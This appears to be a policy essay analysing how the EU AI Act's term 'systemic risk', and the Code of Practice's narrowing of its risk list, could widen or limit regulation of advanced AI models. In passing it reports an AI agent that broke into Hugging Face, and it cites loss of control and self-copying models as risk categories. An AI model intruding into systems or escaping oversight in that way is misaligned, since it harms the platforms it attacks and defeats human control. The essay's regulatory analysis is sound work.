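# Systemic risk, dual-use and societal harm: how broad risk terms can widen AI regulation

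## Broad risk terms and why their width matters

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the most extensive law aimed partly at preventing AI catastrophes. Its strictest rules for AI models apply to the few that could pose what it calls "systemic risk". A company that builds such a model must look for those risks and reduce them.

Suppose a company tests whether its model would help an amateur grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, finds that it would, and blocks those answers. Few people who want a law against AI catastrophes would object to a rule requiring this. Now suppose an official, acting under the same rule, asks the company why its chatbot gave voters a misleading account of a candidate's record. The official could cite *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. Its examples of systemic risk range from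 major accidents and serious harm to public health to "negative effects on democratic processes" and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The list is not exhaustive, since it is introduced by the words "include, but are not limited to". The company could reply that the definition in the articles ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it would have to argue the point.

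Systemic risk is an elastic term, meaning a legal or policy term that people can read more broadly or more narrowly without anyone changing its text. An official, a court or a nervous company can widen its reach through interpretation, possibly without a vote or an announcement. Legislators can also widen a law by amending it, but they do so openly and anyone can read the new words. In 2026, for example, the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

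Problems arise when legislators use terms that can be interpreted broadly to write a catastrophic-risk mandate, meaning a mandate to prevent rare, very large-scale harms, such as harms from mass-casualty weapons or loss of control over AI.

### The EU's rules in outline

The AI Act began as something close to product-safety law. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by how dangerous they were, and the Commission expected the strict rules for "high-risk" uses to cover no more than 5% to 15% of applications (Kutterer 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). ChatGPT, released in late 2022, did not fit this scheme because a model with so many uses has no single one to classify. Negotiators responded with rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy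 and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. It employs more than 125 people in six units, one of which covers AI safety while others cover areas such as health, robotics and innovation (European Commission, *European AI Office*). It is the only enforcer for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines.

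The duties in the Act are general, and the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Providers that sign the Code can show compliance with the Act by following it, while others have to show compliance some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign the Code.

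### Four things that can widen

Arguments about broad risk terms are mostly about which harms they cover. One question is whether systemic risk in the AI Act covers only weapons and runaway systems, or also elections, discrimination and falsehood. The Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed the same four as examples and added a fifth, "threats to fundamental rights", which could bring in discrimination, privacy and speech.

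The models covered can change while the list of harms stays the same. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). This threshold is precise, but more models exceed it as computing gets cheaper. The group can also shrink, because the Commission may change the threshold and a provider may try to show that its model does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding it.

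The duties themselves can also be broad or narrow, depending on how a verb like "mitigate" is read. For pathogens, it could mean blocking a narrow set of answers. For an election, it could mean adding a warning label, refusing to discuss candidates, or delaying a feature until after the vote. A demanding reading makes the law more burdensome even when the harm and the model are the same. A code that specifies which steps are enough makes it less burdensome, or at least more predictable.

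Finally, enforcement can widen when a voluntary commitment becomes a standard for deciding fines, or when an office gains new responsibilities. The AI Office already enforces the Act's transparency rules and bans for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for systems inside very large online platforms. The same office therefore examines how a company tested its model for bioweapons risk and checks whether the company's chatbot identifies itself as a machine. A broad mandate can still be narrow in practice if the office lacks the staff to enforce it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

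### Systemic risk before AI

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) gives one of its most widely quoted definitions: the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The main sign is that most of the parts move together. A bank that collapses under its own bad loans harms its owners and customers. The risk becomes systemic if Bank A defaults on Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B then defaults on Bank C, and so on.

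Kaufman and Scott found that even banking specialists used "systemic risk" in three ways. Some meant a big shock that hits most of the economy at once, some meant a chain of defaults, and others meant a scare in which investors see one bank fail and pull their money out of every bank that looks similar. Systemic risk is most common, almost by definition, when it means any big shock. Chains of defaults are rarer. Kaufman and Scott cite one simulation of lending between US banks in early 1998, which assumed that the largest borrower failed and that its lenders lost 40% of what it owed them. Between two and six other banks failed as a result, together holding less than 1% of all bank assets. A regulator whose job was to prevent "systemic risk" would therefore have had much more to do if the term meant any big shock than if it meant a chain of defaults.

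After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board and defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. This definition specifies the system at risk and the kind of damage that counts, but it is still broad. The next sentence of the regulation adds that every type of financial intermediary may be systemically important "to some degree", and a European Union amendment of 2019 extended the definition to cover serious harm to the economy of a single member state, provided the working of the internal market also suffers. The breadth places little burden on banks, though, because the Board can only issue warnings and recommendations. Those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not. The same wording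 would matter more if applied by a body that can levy fines, as the AI Office can.

By 2010 the term "systemic risk" was already in use outside finance. In 2003 the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century*, which covered natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious disease, food safety and terrorism. According to Limn's *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System*, severe storms, the BSE cattle disease, major blackouts and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted the report. It defined a systemic risk as one that affects "the systems on which society depends". In *Things are different today*, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) asked how large the impact had to be, how many people made up a society, and how much they had to depend on a system before it counted. They found no answers in the OECD's work and saw no plausible way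 to supply them. They also criticised Kaufman and Scott's definition, noting that it also fits the lighting of a match.

EU lawmakers then brought the term "systemic risk" into technology law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which regulates online platforms and search engines, uses it for harms such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections. The DSA lists categories of systemic risk but does not define it. The term entered the AI Act late, in the political deal of December 2023, and Kutterer traces part of the Act's new systemic-risk category to the DSA.

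The meaning of "systemic risk" changed when the term moved from finance to AI regulation. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that in finance the danger is internal to the system, with one institution dragging down the next. With AI models, much of the danger lies in what a model does to the society around it, which can include eroding democracy and deepening inequality. The AI Act's version of systemic risk therefore covers a far wider range of harms than the financial version, but a narrower range of sources. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act looks for the source of the risk in the capabilities of single frontier models, whereas decades of research on finance looked at how the parts interact. Many modest models that all fail in the same way at the same moment would worry a bank supervisor, but they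 might not count as a systemic risk under the Act.

### Overreach and loopholes

The case against vague wording is older than AI law. The economist John Taylor argued in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010) that a clear definition of systemic risk would limit bank bailouts, because a government would have no grounds to rescue a firm whose failure did not meet it. Without a clear definition, he wrote, anybody could cry "systemic risk" and frighten officials into acting. In Taylor's example, vagueness benefits the firms that want the money at least as much as the state.

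In AI, the worry is that vague terms give a safety body power over ordinary uses of the technology. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* criticizes the Commission's sole power to decide which models are systemic, using "quite vague criteria" that it can itself adapt. Hacker and colleagues, who want a broader concept themselves, report fears among legal scholars that the DSA's open list exposes its interpretation to political pressure. Even if the regulator never acts, a company unsure whether "democratic processes" falls within its duties may decide that the cheapest course is a chatbot that won't discuss candidates. Broad terms should also trouble people who care mainly about catastrophes, because a small office that spends time on misleading campaign answers has less time for pathogens.

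People who fear loopholes point to harms that a fixed list of risks leaves out. Renn and colleagues quote Christian Noyer, then governor of the French central bank, who called systemic risk the risk that financial regulation had failed to capture. For AI, Hacker and colleagues name discrimination at scale, mass errors of fact and interactions among many AI agents as dangers that can destabilise institutions and still fall outside current definitions. They add that these definitions may miss a small system embedded in critical infrastructure while covering a huge model that few people use. Carey, who dislikes the vagueness of the term, also sees a gap, because the Act recognises systemic risk in models but largely leaves it unaddressed in the products built on them, where people are harmed.

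Renn and colleagues thought that Taylor and Noyer differed over which actions by a regulator are legitimate. If that is right, no count of harms will fully settle the matter, but some evidence should still move both sides. The wording of a definition alone is weak evidence of overreach, because a regulator may never use all the power it allows. A formal demand, order or fine that rests on systemic risk and concerns lawful speech would be strong evidence. So would a provider that cut back lawful answers and gave the duty as its reason, though companies seldom announce this. An imagined harm is weak evidence of a loophole, particularly where a different law applies. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation of the platform X under the DSA over sexual images made with its Grok tool, so a narrow reading of the AI Act did not leave those images without a regulator. A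 serious harm or near miss from a model that no rule reached would show a loophole, and a provider that refused to examine a danger because it was not on the list would come close to showing one.

Enforcement has so far produced little of either. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. One set covered model safety and security, external evaluation and post-release monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. The reported subjects do not include elections.

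Those who warn of loopholes have no clear case yet either. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) presents the intrusion as the type of systemic risk that the Act was meant for. The incident involved a cyberattack and loss of control, which even the shortest list covers, so it tested how quickly the regulator could act more than how broadly the risk terms were worded. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

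## What counts as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, has "a significant impact on the Union market" and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products other companies build on it. The market impact may come from the models' reach. It may also come from harm, whether it has already happened or could reasonably be foreseen, to any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole".

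The definition helps to decide which models belong in the Act's top tier and determines which risks their providers must look for. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads the Act as letting providers choose, under the Commission's supervision, which of the risks they have assessed to mitigate and how. On this reading, a broad definition adds more assessment work than mitigation work, at least until the Commission disagrees with a provider's choice.

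The Act's definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities have not changed since 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions for small and mid-sized companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the other two definitions untouched. Whether something is a safety component helps to decide whether an AI system counts as high-risk, and lawmakers explained that the old wording risked extending the high-risk label "beyond what is justified". Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as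 a safety component, whatever its purpose. Lawmakers therefore narrowed one broad term out of concern about overreach and left systemic risk alone. This is only weak evidence that they were content with the definition of systemic risk, since the amending law dealt mostly with high-risk systems.

### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act narrows its definition of systemic risk mainly by requiring the risk to be "specific to" these capabilities. Hacker and colleagues think "specific to" can have three meanings, and how far the definition narrows depends on which one applies.

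On a category reading, a risk counts as systemic only if its whole type is unique to the most advanced models. Help with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns or bioterrorism would not qualify, because older models can already assist somewhat with each.

If "specific" refers to the level of risk, the type of risk can be old, but the amount of it must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so one can compare models on those terms. In an invented example, an older model might give an amateur one chance in a million of causing an outbreak, while a new model gives the same amateur one chance in ten thousand. The outbreak is equally bad either way, but the risk is a hundred times larger, and that increase makes the risk specific to the new model. Researchers call this kind of extra help "uplift".

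On a presence reading, a capability qualifies if the most advanced models have it, even if weaker models have it too. Writing text and generating images would qualify, so large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) would both count as systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a wider definition but conclude that the level reading prevails. That reading fits both the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, where lawmakers wrote that systemic risks increase with model capabilities, which implies a matter of degree. They cite Article 51 against the presence reading. Under that article, officials identify high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and presume them from the amount of computation used in training. That would make little sense if the capability were ordinary text production, which small, cheap models can also do.

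They also rely on paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under paragraph 34, a provider can argue that its model presents no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. Paragraph 35 calls for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and expected use of tools. If writing text were a high-impact capability, no provider of a language model could use this defence. In an earlier paragraph the Commission describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which is also hard to reconcile with the presence reading.

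Paragraphs 34 and 35 of the guidelines concern which models belong in the top tier and do not address whether "specific" refers to a type of risk or to its level. The better argument against reading it as a type is that this would exclude bioterrorism, cyberattacks and nearly every other risk. The guidelines also do not bind anyone outside the European Commission. In them, the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines in the meantime.

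If the level reading is right, a risk that is about equally large in strong and weak models is not systemic, even if it is catastrophic, while an everyday harm could be systemic if it is larger in stronger models. Hallucinations are hard to classify because the risk seems to shrink with capability. Chelli and colleagues (2024), whom Hacker and colleagues cite, measured hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, and other studies also find that rates fall as models grow. Hacker and colleagues therefore see at best a narrow way to include hallucinations, on the grounds that a stronger model's errors may be more convincing, with sources that look right, so people may be more likely to act on them.

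Hacker and colleagues count environmental damage as a systemic risk under the Act, because the most advanced models consume disproportionately more energy and water. A provider could reply that emissions come from computing rather than from any capability, which seems the more natural reading of the Act. But if Hacker and colleagues are right, a definition that seems designed for risks like pathogens would cover carbon emissions and might exclude false statements about election candidates.

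The comparison also changes over time. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as models improve. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", since a model can drop out of the top tier while the danger it poses stays the same. The same could happen with risks. If last year's models already gave amateurs a lot of help with pathogens, and this year's give slightly more, the increase might no longer count as significant, which would be a perverse result for a catastrophic-risk mandate. A regulator could avoid this by comparing new models with much older ones, or with no model at all, but Article 3(65) doesn't specify a baseline.

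Safeguards are another point of disagreement. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient, since a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might not pose such a risk. The European Commission agrees that a very capable model may, exceptionally, present no systemic risk, but it does not accept guardrails as a reason. Under paragraph 40 of its guidelines, the risk still exists after the provider has mitigated it, and the provider must keep assessing it. A model can therefore fall outside the definition only if it is less capable or if there is some other reason why it poses no systemic risk.

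Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects to the focus on capabilities altogether. She argues that lawmakers assumed a causal link between capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating it, and treated a contested concept as settled. In her view, companies will then concentrate on technical compliance, although the institutions and circumstances around a model do much to determine whether it harms anyone. Her criticism fits Article 3(65) better than it fits Recital 110, which lists misuse, access to tools and distribution strategies among the influences on systemic risk.

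Hacker and colleagues propose separating the concept of systemic risk from the choice of who must manage it. Legislators would accept that models of any size can create systemic risk and state openly that only some providers have the strict duties, for practical reasons such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement. This would be more honest, but it would also remove the strongest limit on which harms count, so the providers still covered would have more to assess.

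### "A significant impact on the Union market"

In Article 3(65), "significant" describes the impact on the market, and the negative effects on health, safety or rights have no such threshold of their own. The meaning of "Union market" therefore determines in what way a harm must be serious to count as a systemic risk.

On a commercial reading, the risk has to disturb trade, employment or some other part of the economy, so a campaign that distorted an election would not obviously qualify. The Act's history supports this reading. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise rules for the internal market, and the Act grew out of product-safety law.

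The constitutional reading treats the market as a space created and regulated by law, including fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights is itself an impact on the market. Hacker and colleagues prefer this reading. They note that Article 3(65) describes a market impact arising from negative effects on fundamental rights, and that Article 1 lists the protection of those rights among the Act's aims. They admit that the wording is not conclusive, because it still requires separate proof of a market impact. They want guidelines or a new recital to confirm the constitutional reading, and would eventually delete the reference to the market.

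Palumbo reaches a similar result by comparing the AI Act with the DSA, which refers to systemic risks "in the Union" without mentioning a market. The EU adopted both laws under Article 114, so both should be read with the internal market in mind, and the different wording may not matter in practice. But the shared legal basis can also support the opposite conclusion. The DSA's drafters relied on Article 114 without limiting systemic risk to market effects, which suggests that the AI Act's drafters did not need to mention the market either. A provider's lawyer would therefore argue that they mentioned it for a reason.

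Even the commercial reading would exclude less than it seems to, because most large harms cost money. Hacker and colleagues argue that biased hiring tools prevent good matches between workers and jobs, and that biased credit scoring restricts access to capital. Both effects are economic. The reading matters most for harms people suffer as citizens rather than as workers or customers, such as damage to elections and public debate.

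The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is also broad because the market impact can arise from the models' reach alone, without any of the listed harms. Recital 111, in the text published by the Council of the EU, is looser still, treating either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to reach as enough to put a model in the top tier. Popularity alone should not be enough under the article, though, because the definition still requires a risk of harm specific to high-impact capabilities.

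Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, criticises the definition for using both "high-impact" and "significant impact", which makes it unclear where the risk has to originate and how far it has to affect the internal market. His main worry is that providers will exploit the confusion. A company could concede that a risk is significant but claim that it is not "systemic", or that it fits none of the categories in the Code. Providers make the first assessment of their own models, so they are the first to interpret the term, and they have a financial reason to interpret it narrowly.

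### "The society as a whole"

Palumbo points out that the definition's list of protected interests may be open in effect, because its last item, "society as a whole", is so vague. The list otherwise looks closed. It has no "such as" or "including", and a risk that affected none of the named interests could qualify only through reach. Palumbo thinks "society as a whole" could cover long-term consequences such as unemployment and inequality, where the link to AI is hard to establish. As further evidence, Palumbo notes that the Code identifies systemic risks that do not appear in the definition. This point seems weaker, because chemical weapons and cyberattacks damage health, safety and security, all of which the definition names.

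Deleting "society as a whole" would not narrow "systemic risk" back to catastrophes, because the definition also covers fundamental rights. In EU law these include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and Article 1 of the Act also lists democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection under that heading. An official could therefore use fundamental rights to bring in elections or biased hiring. Fundamental rights also give a company some defence against overreach. If the Commission pressed it to make a chatbot refuse lawful questions about candidates, the company could answer that the refusals would restrict freedom of expression.

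The words "actual or reasonably foreseeable" also widen the term, because a provider has to consider harms that have not yet happened. A law against catastrophes could hardly omit them. But they apply to every interest on the list, so a provider must also try to foresee effects on privacy or public debate, and those forecasts are harder to check than a model's ability to find software flaws.

### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

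The Act's requirement that a systemic risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" seems to exclude isolated failures. If a chatbot gives one user bad medical advice because of a fault in one company's app, the problem does not spread through the chain. If the fault is in the model, every product built on that model may inherit it. Hacker and colleagues call this "vertical" spread, from the model down into services, and contrast it with the "horizontal" spread of content between users, which the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers.

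Almost any persistent flaw in a widely used general-purpose AI model meets the propagation condition. Article 3(65) requires only that the risk "can be" propagated, and a general-purpose model is by definition one that other companies can integrate into many products.

The phrase "propagated at scale across the value chain" fits bias better than it fits bioweapons. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly passes the same tendency to every recruitment tool built on it. A pathogen spreads through people, and a single user of a single chatbot could be enough to start an outbreak. The phrase covers bioweapons only if what propagates is the dangerous capability, which each product built on the model makes available to more people. That is a reasonable interpretation, and the Code of Practice is evidently compatible with it, since it includes biological risks among the four that signatories must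 assess. But the Act's drafters seem to have had something closer to a defective component in mind.

### Recital 110 beside the article

Recital 110 begins with an open list of examples of systemic risk and later lists concerns that "international approaches" had identified. These include misuse, loss of control, CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that control physical systems, copy themselves or train other models. The list also covers harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, harm to privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". The recital puts models that copy themselves and models that discriminate in the same sentence, without ranking them. The passage on discrimination refers to risks to "individuals, communities or societies", although people usually contrast harm to individuals with systemic harm.

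The opening list is also broad because it includes the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" itself, while for accidents, critical sectors and democratic processes it covers only negative effects. Taken literally, the spread of false content is on the list even if it has no negative effects.

According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Recital 110 can therefore help someone choose between two plausible readings of Article 3(65), but the risks it names must still meet the article's conditions. False content, for example, counts as a systemic risk only if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the market and can spread down the value chain.

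An official who wants systemic risk to cover elections can cite the recital's examples. A company that wants to exclude elections can cite the recital's sentence tying systemic risk to growing capabilities, which Hacker and colleagues use to support the level reading, and then ask for proof that its newest model is worse for elections than the last one. The official can reply that the same sentence also mentions growing reach.

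### Three cases

Suppose a company releases one of the most advanced models and three complaints follow. The first is that the model guided an amateur through making a pathogen, solving problems that earlier models could not. The second is that a political campaign used it to hold tailored conversations with millions of voters and persuade them to support one candidate. The third is that recruiters in many countries use CV-sorting software built on the model, which marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names.

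| Test in Article 3(65) | Help with a bioweapon | Election persuasion | Biased CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Specific to", category reading | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "Specific to", level reading | Passes | Depends on evidence | Disputed |
| "Specific to", presence reading | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Union market", commercial reading | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |
| "Union market", constitutional reading | Passes | Passes | Passes |
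| Protected interests | Passes: public health | Passes: democracy | Passes: non-discrimination |
| Propagation at scale | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes |

The three readings of "specific to" and two readings of "Union market" make six combinations. The bioweapon case meets the definition in four of them. No case meets it in the other two, which use the category reading. All three cases clearly meet the definition only when the presence reading is combined with the constitutional reading.

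On the level reading, whether election persuasion counts as a systemic risk depends on what makes the campaign dangerous. If the new model changes more minds per conversation than older models do, the risk is greater and may be specific to that model. If the danger comes only from the low cost of talking to millions of people, and older models are just as cheap to run, the campaign probably doesn't qualify. It would also have to meet the market test, which on the commercial reading requires an explanation of how a changed election result affects trade.

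Hacker and colleagues collected mixed evidence on bias in CV screening. Training with human feedback reduces some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias, meaning unequal associations that are not stated openly in a model's output, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. In a large comparison, Jeong and colleagues (2024) found that bias varies with the model and the context, and that greater scale does not guarantee fairness. Hacker's team still concludes that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because companies use the most advanced models more widely and users trust them more. A provider would have good grounds to dispute this conclusion, because the Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" a model's capabilities, and wide use is a matter of reach.

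Under the level reading, the law's scope therefore depends partly on research. A convincing study showing that each new generation of models is better at changing votes could bring elections within the definition without any change to the text, and a study showing that newer models discriminate less could take hiring out. This should somewhat reassure people who fear overreach, because an official would need evidence of an increase, not just an example from Recital 110. It is less reassuring for job applicants rejected by a biased model, who are no better off if an older model would have rejected them too.

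The Act also covers the two everyday cases through Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, which includes software that filters job applications and systems intended to influence how people vote. The strict rules for those uses do not depend on the definition of systemic risk, but the European Union's 2026 amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, discrimination law still applies to an employer who relies on a biased tool, but under a narrow reading of systemic risk, the Act itself requires little of the company that built it.

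## How the Code of Practice narrowed the list of risks

Article 3(65) of the AI Act does not settle whether biased hiring software or election persuasion is a systemic risk, and lawmakers left much of the answer to the Code. Under Article 56, the Code is meant to identify the type and nature of systemic risks, and under Recital 116 it should help establish a taxonomy of them.

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting, known as the chairs and vice-chairs, produced three drafts and a final text. Across these versions, they cut the list of risks that every signatory must assess from six to four. They also tightened the rule for risks outside the list, so the Code narrowed less than the list did.

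| Text | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | False information | Risks outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Listed, if large-scale and illegal | Listed, under persuasion and manipulation | Signatories may add them |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Listed, with exceptions | Covered only as part of a manipulation campaign | Signatories must consider them |
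| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Off the list, for "potential consideration" | Off the list, for "potential consideration" | Signatories must select any that are foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four | Off the list, but an example to draw on | Off the list, but an example to draw on | Signatories must look for them and assess any that pass three tests |

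### From six risks to five

The Code's first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its six risks were cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The persuasion item was very broad, covering election interference, large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". Signatories could choose to add other risks, such as major accidents or mass privacy infringements. The drafters acknowledged their uncertainty and asked readers what makes a risk systemic.

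CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels group that works on human rights in technology policy, thought the list's priorities were backwards. Cyber offence and CBRN came first, although the group saw little evidence at the time that AI models added much to the danger from existing technology. Discrimination came last, despite extensive research on bias in existing models. CDT Europe wanted to broaden the discrimination item by deleting "large-scale", which could lead companies to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to models. It also wanted to add privacy, mass surveillance and sexual abuse images to the list.

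Although CDT Europe wanted to broaden one term because it feared discrimination, it asked in the same submission for narrower definitions of risks involving persuasion and disinformation. It pointed out that every political campaign tries to persuade people, and that what someone calls disinformation often depends on their politics. A company looking for falsehoods could therefore end up censoring lawful speech. CDT Europe also asked for safeguards based on how users behave instead of what they write.

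Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) objected instead that the list followed the safety policies of a few large developers, which made it easier to win their agreement but left everyone else with priorities they had not chosen. The company considered discrimination better supported by evidence than most of the other items, but doubted that anyone could tie it to measurable traits of a model without knowing how a customer would use the model. In its view, the list almost left out the most likely source of systemic harm, careless deployment on a huge scale. One of its examples was a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code.

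The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* split the risks into two tiers. It merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. It also renamed the persuasion item "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and removed the mention of misinformation. Discrimination stayed on the list, but the draft excluded lawful expression and deliberate misuse. It would have covered a benefits system that wrongly rejected applicants from one ethnic group, but not a racist pamphlet that someone wrote with a chatbot.

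The lower tier held risks that signatories had to consider when looking for further systemic risks, including accidents, surveillance, sexual abuse images and harm to democratic processes. The drafters also published their criteria for the upper tier. Some came from Article 3(65), and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it spreads and whether it is reversible. The rest were practical, such as whether a model provider could meaningfully assess the risk with methods that exist or could reasonably be developed. In December 2024 the drafters evidently thought discrimination met enough of these criteria to stay on the list.

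The AI Office added a note to this draft questioning whether the list belonged there. The Office said systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that did not sign the Code, so parts of the list might fit better in its guidelines. The drafters kept the list in the Code, so a non-signatory such as Meta has the Act's definition but no agreed list.

### The third draft

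The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the mandatory list to four risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It moved discrimination, privacy, sexual abuse images, democratic processes and false content to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration".

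They said they had narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they thought other rules dealt better with some of the risks they had dropped. They named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the DSA, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law) and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms.

Critics quickly described the appendix as optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the working groups, said the drafters had downgraded fundamental rights. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) argued that the changes weakened safeguards for no clear purpose and harmed the information environment. A critic in Tech Policy Press called the list of optional risks "shockingly broad".

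Under Measure II.3.1 of the draft, signatories "shall" select a further risk if they can reasonably foresee that the model will pose it and if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so "optional" was not quite accurate. The first draft was weaker, saying only that signatories "may" identify other risks. But each signatory judged for itself whether a risk met the conditions, and the appendix's title gave it little encouragement to look for further risks. Signatories also had heavier duties for the four listed risks. For each of these, they had to define measurable levels of risk, including one they would regard as unacceptable, whereas such levels were optional for other risks.

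### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025 a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology policy, became public. Its eight signatories had negotiated the AI Act. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on it, Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states, and politicians from the centre-right, liberal and Green groups. The signatories wrote that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary, and that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code of practice. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

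The examples given of what the Code had to cover included providers that adopt "more extreme political positions", facilitate foreign interference or election manipulation, contribute to discrimination, restrict freedom of information or spread illegal content.

The negotiators' legal argument was that classifying a model and assessing its risks are separate steps. Classification depends on the model's capabilities, or else on its size and reach. Once a model is in the top tier, its provider must assess whatever systemic risks it poses, and the negotiators saw no reason to ask again whether each risk stems from high-impact capabilities. They accused the drafters of confusing the test for classifying models with the list of harms. They also compared the Act with the DSA, under which, they argued, the risks of a designated service are significant by nature and need no further narrowing.

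The Act does separate the classification of models (Article 51) from their providers' duties (Article 55). But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) defines as risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so that condition applies to the duties too. The negotiators quoted the definition's list of protected interests but left out its opening words, which set this condition. The comparison with the DSA also gives them little support, because that law doesn't define systemic risk and has no equivalent condition.

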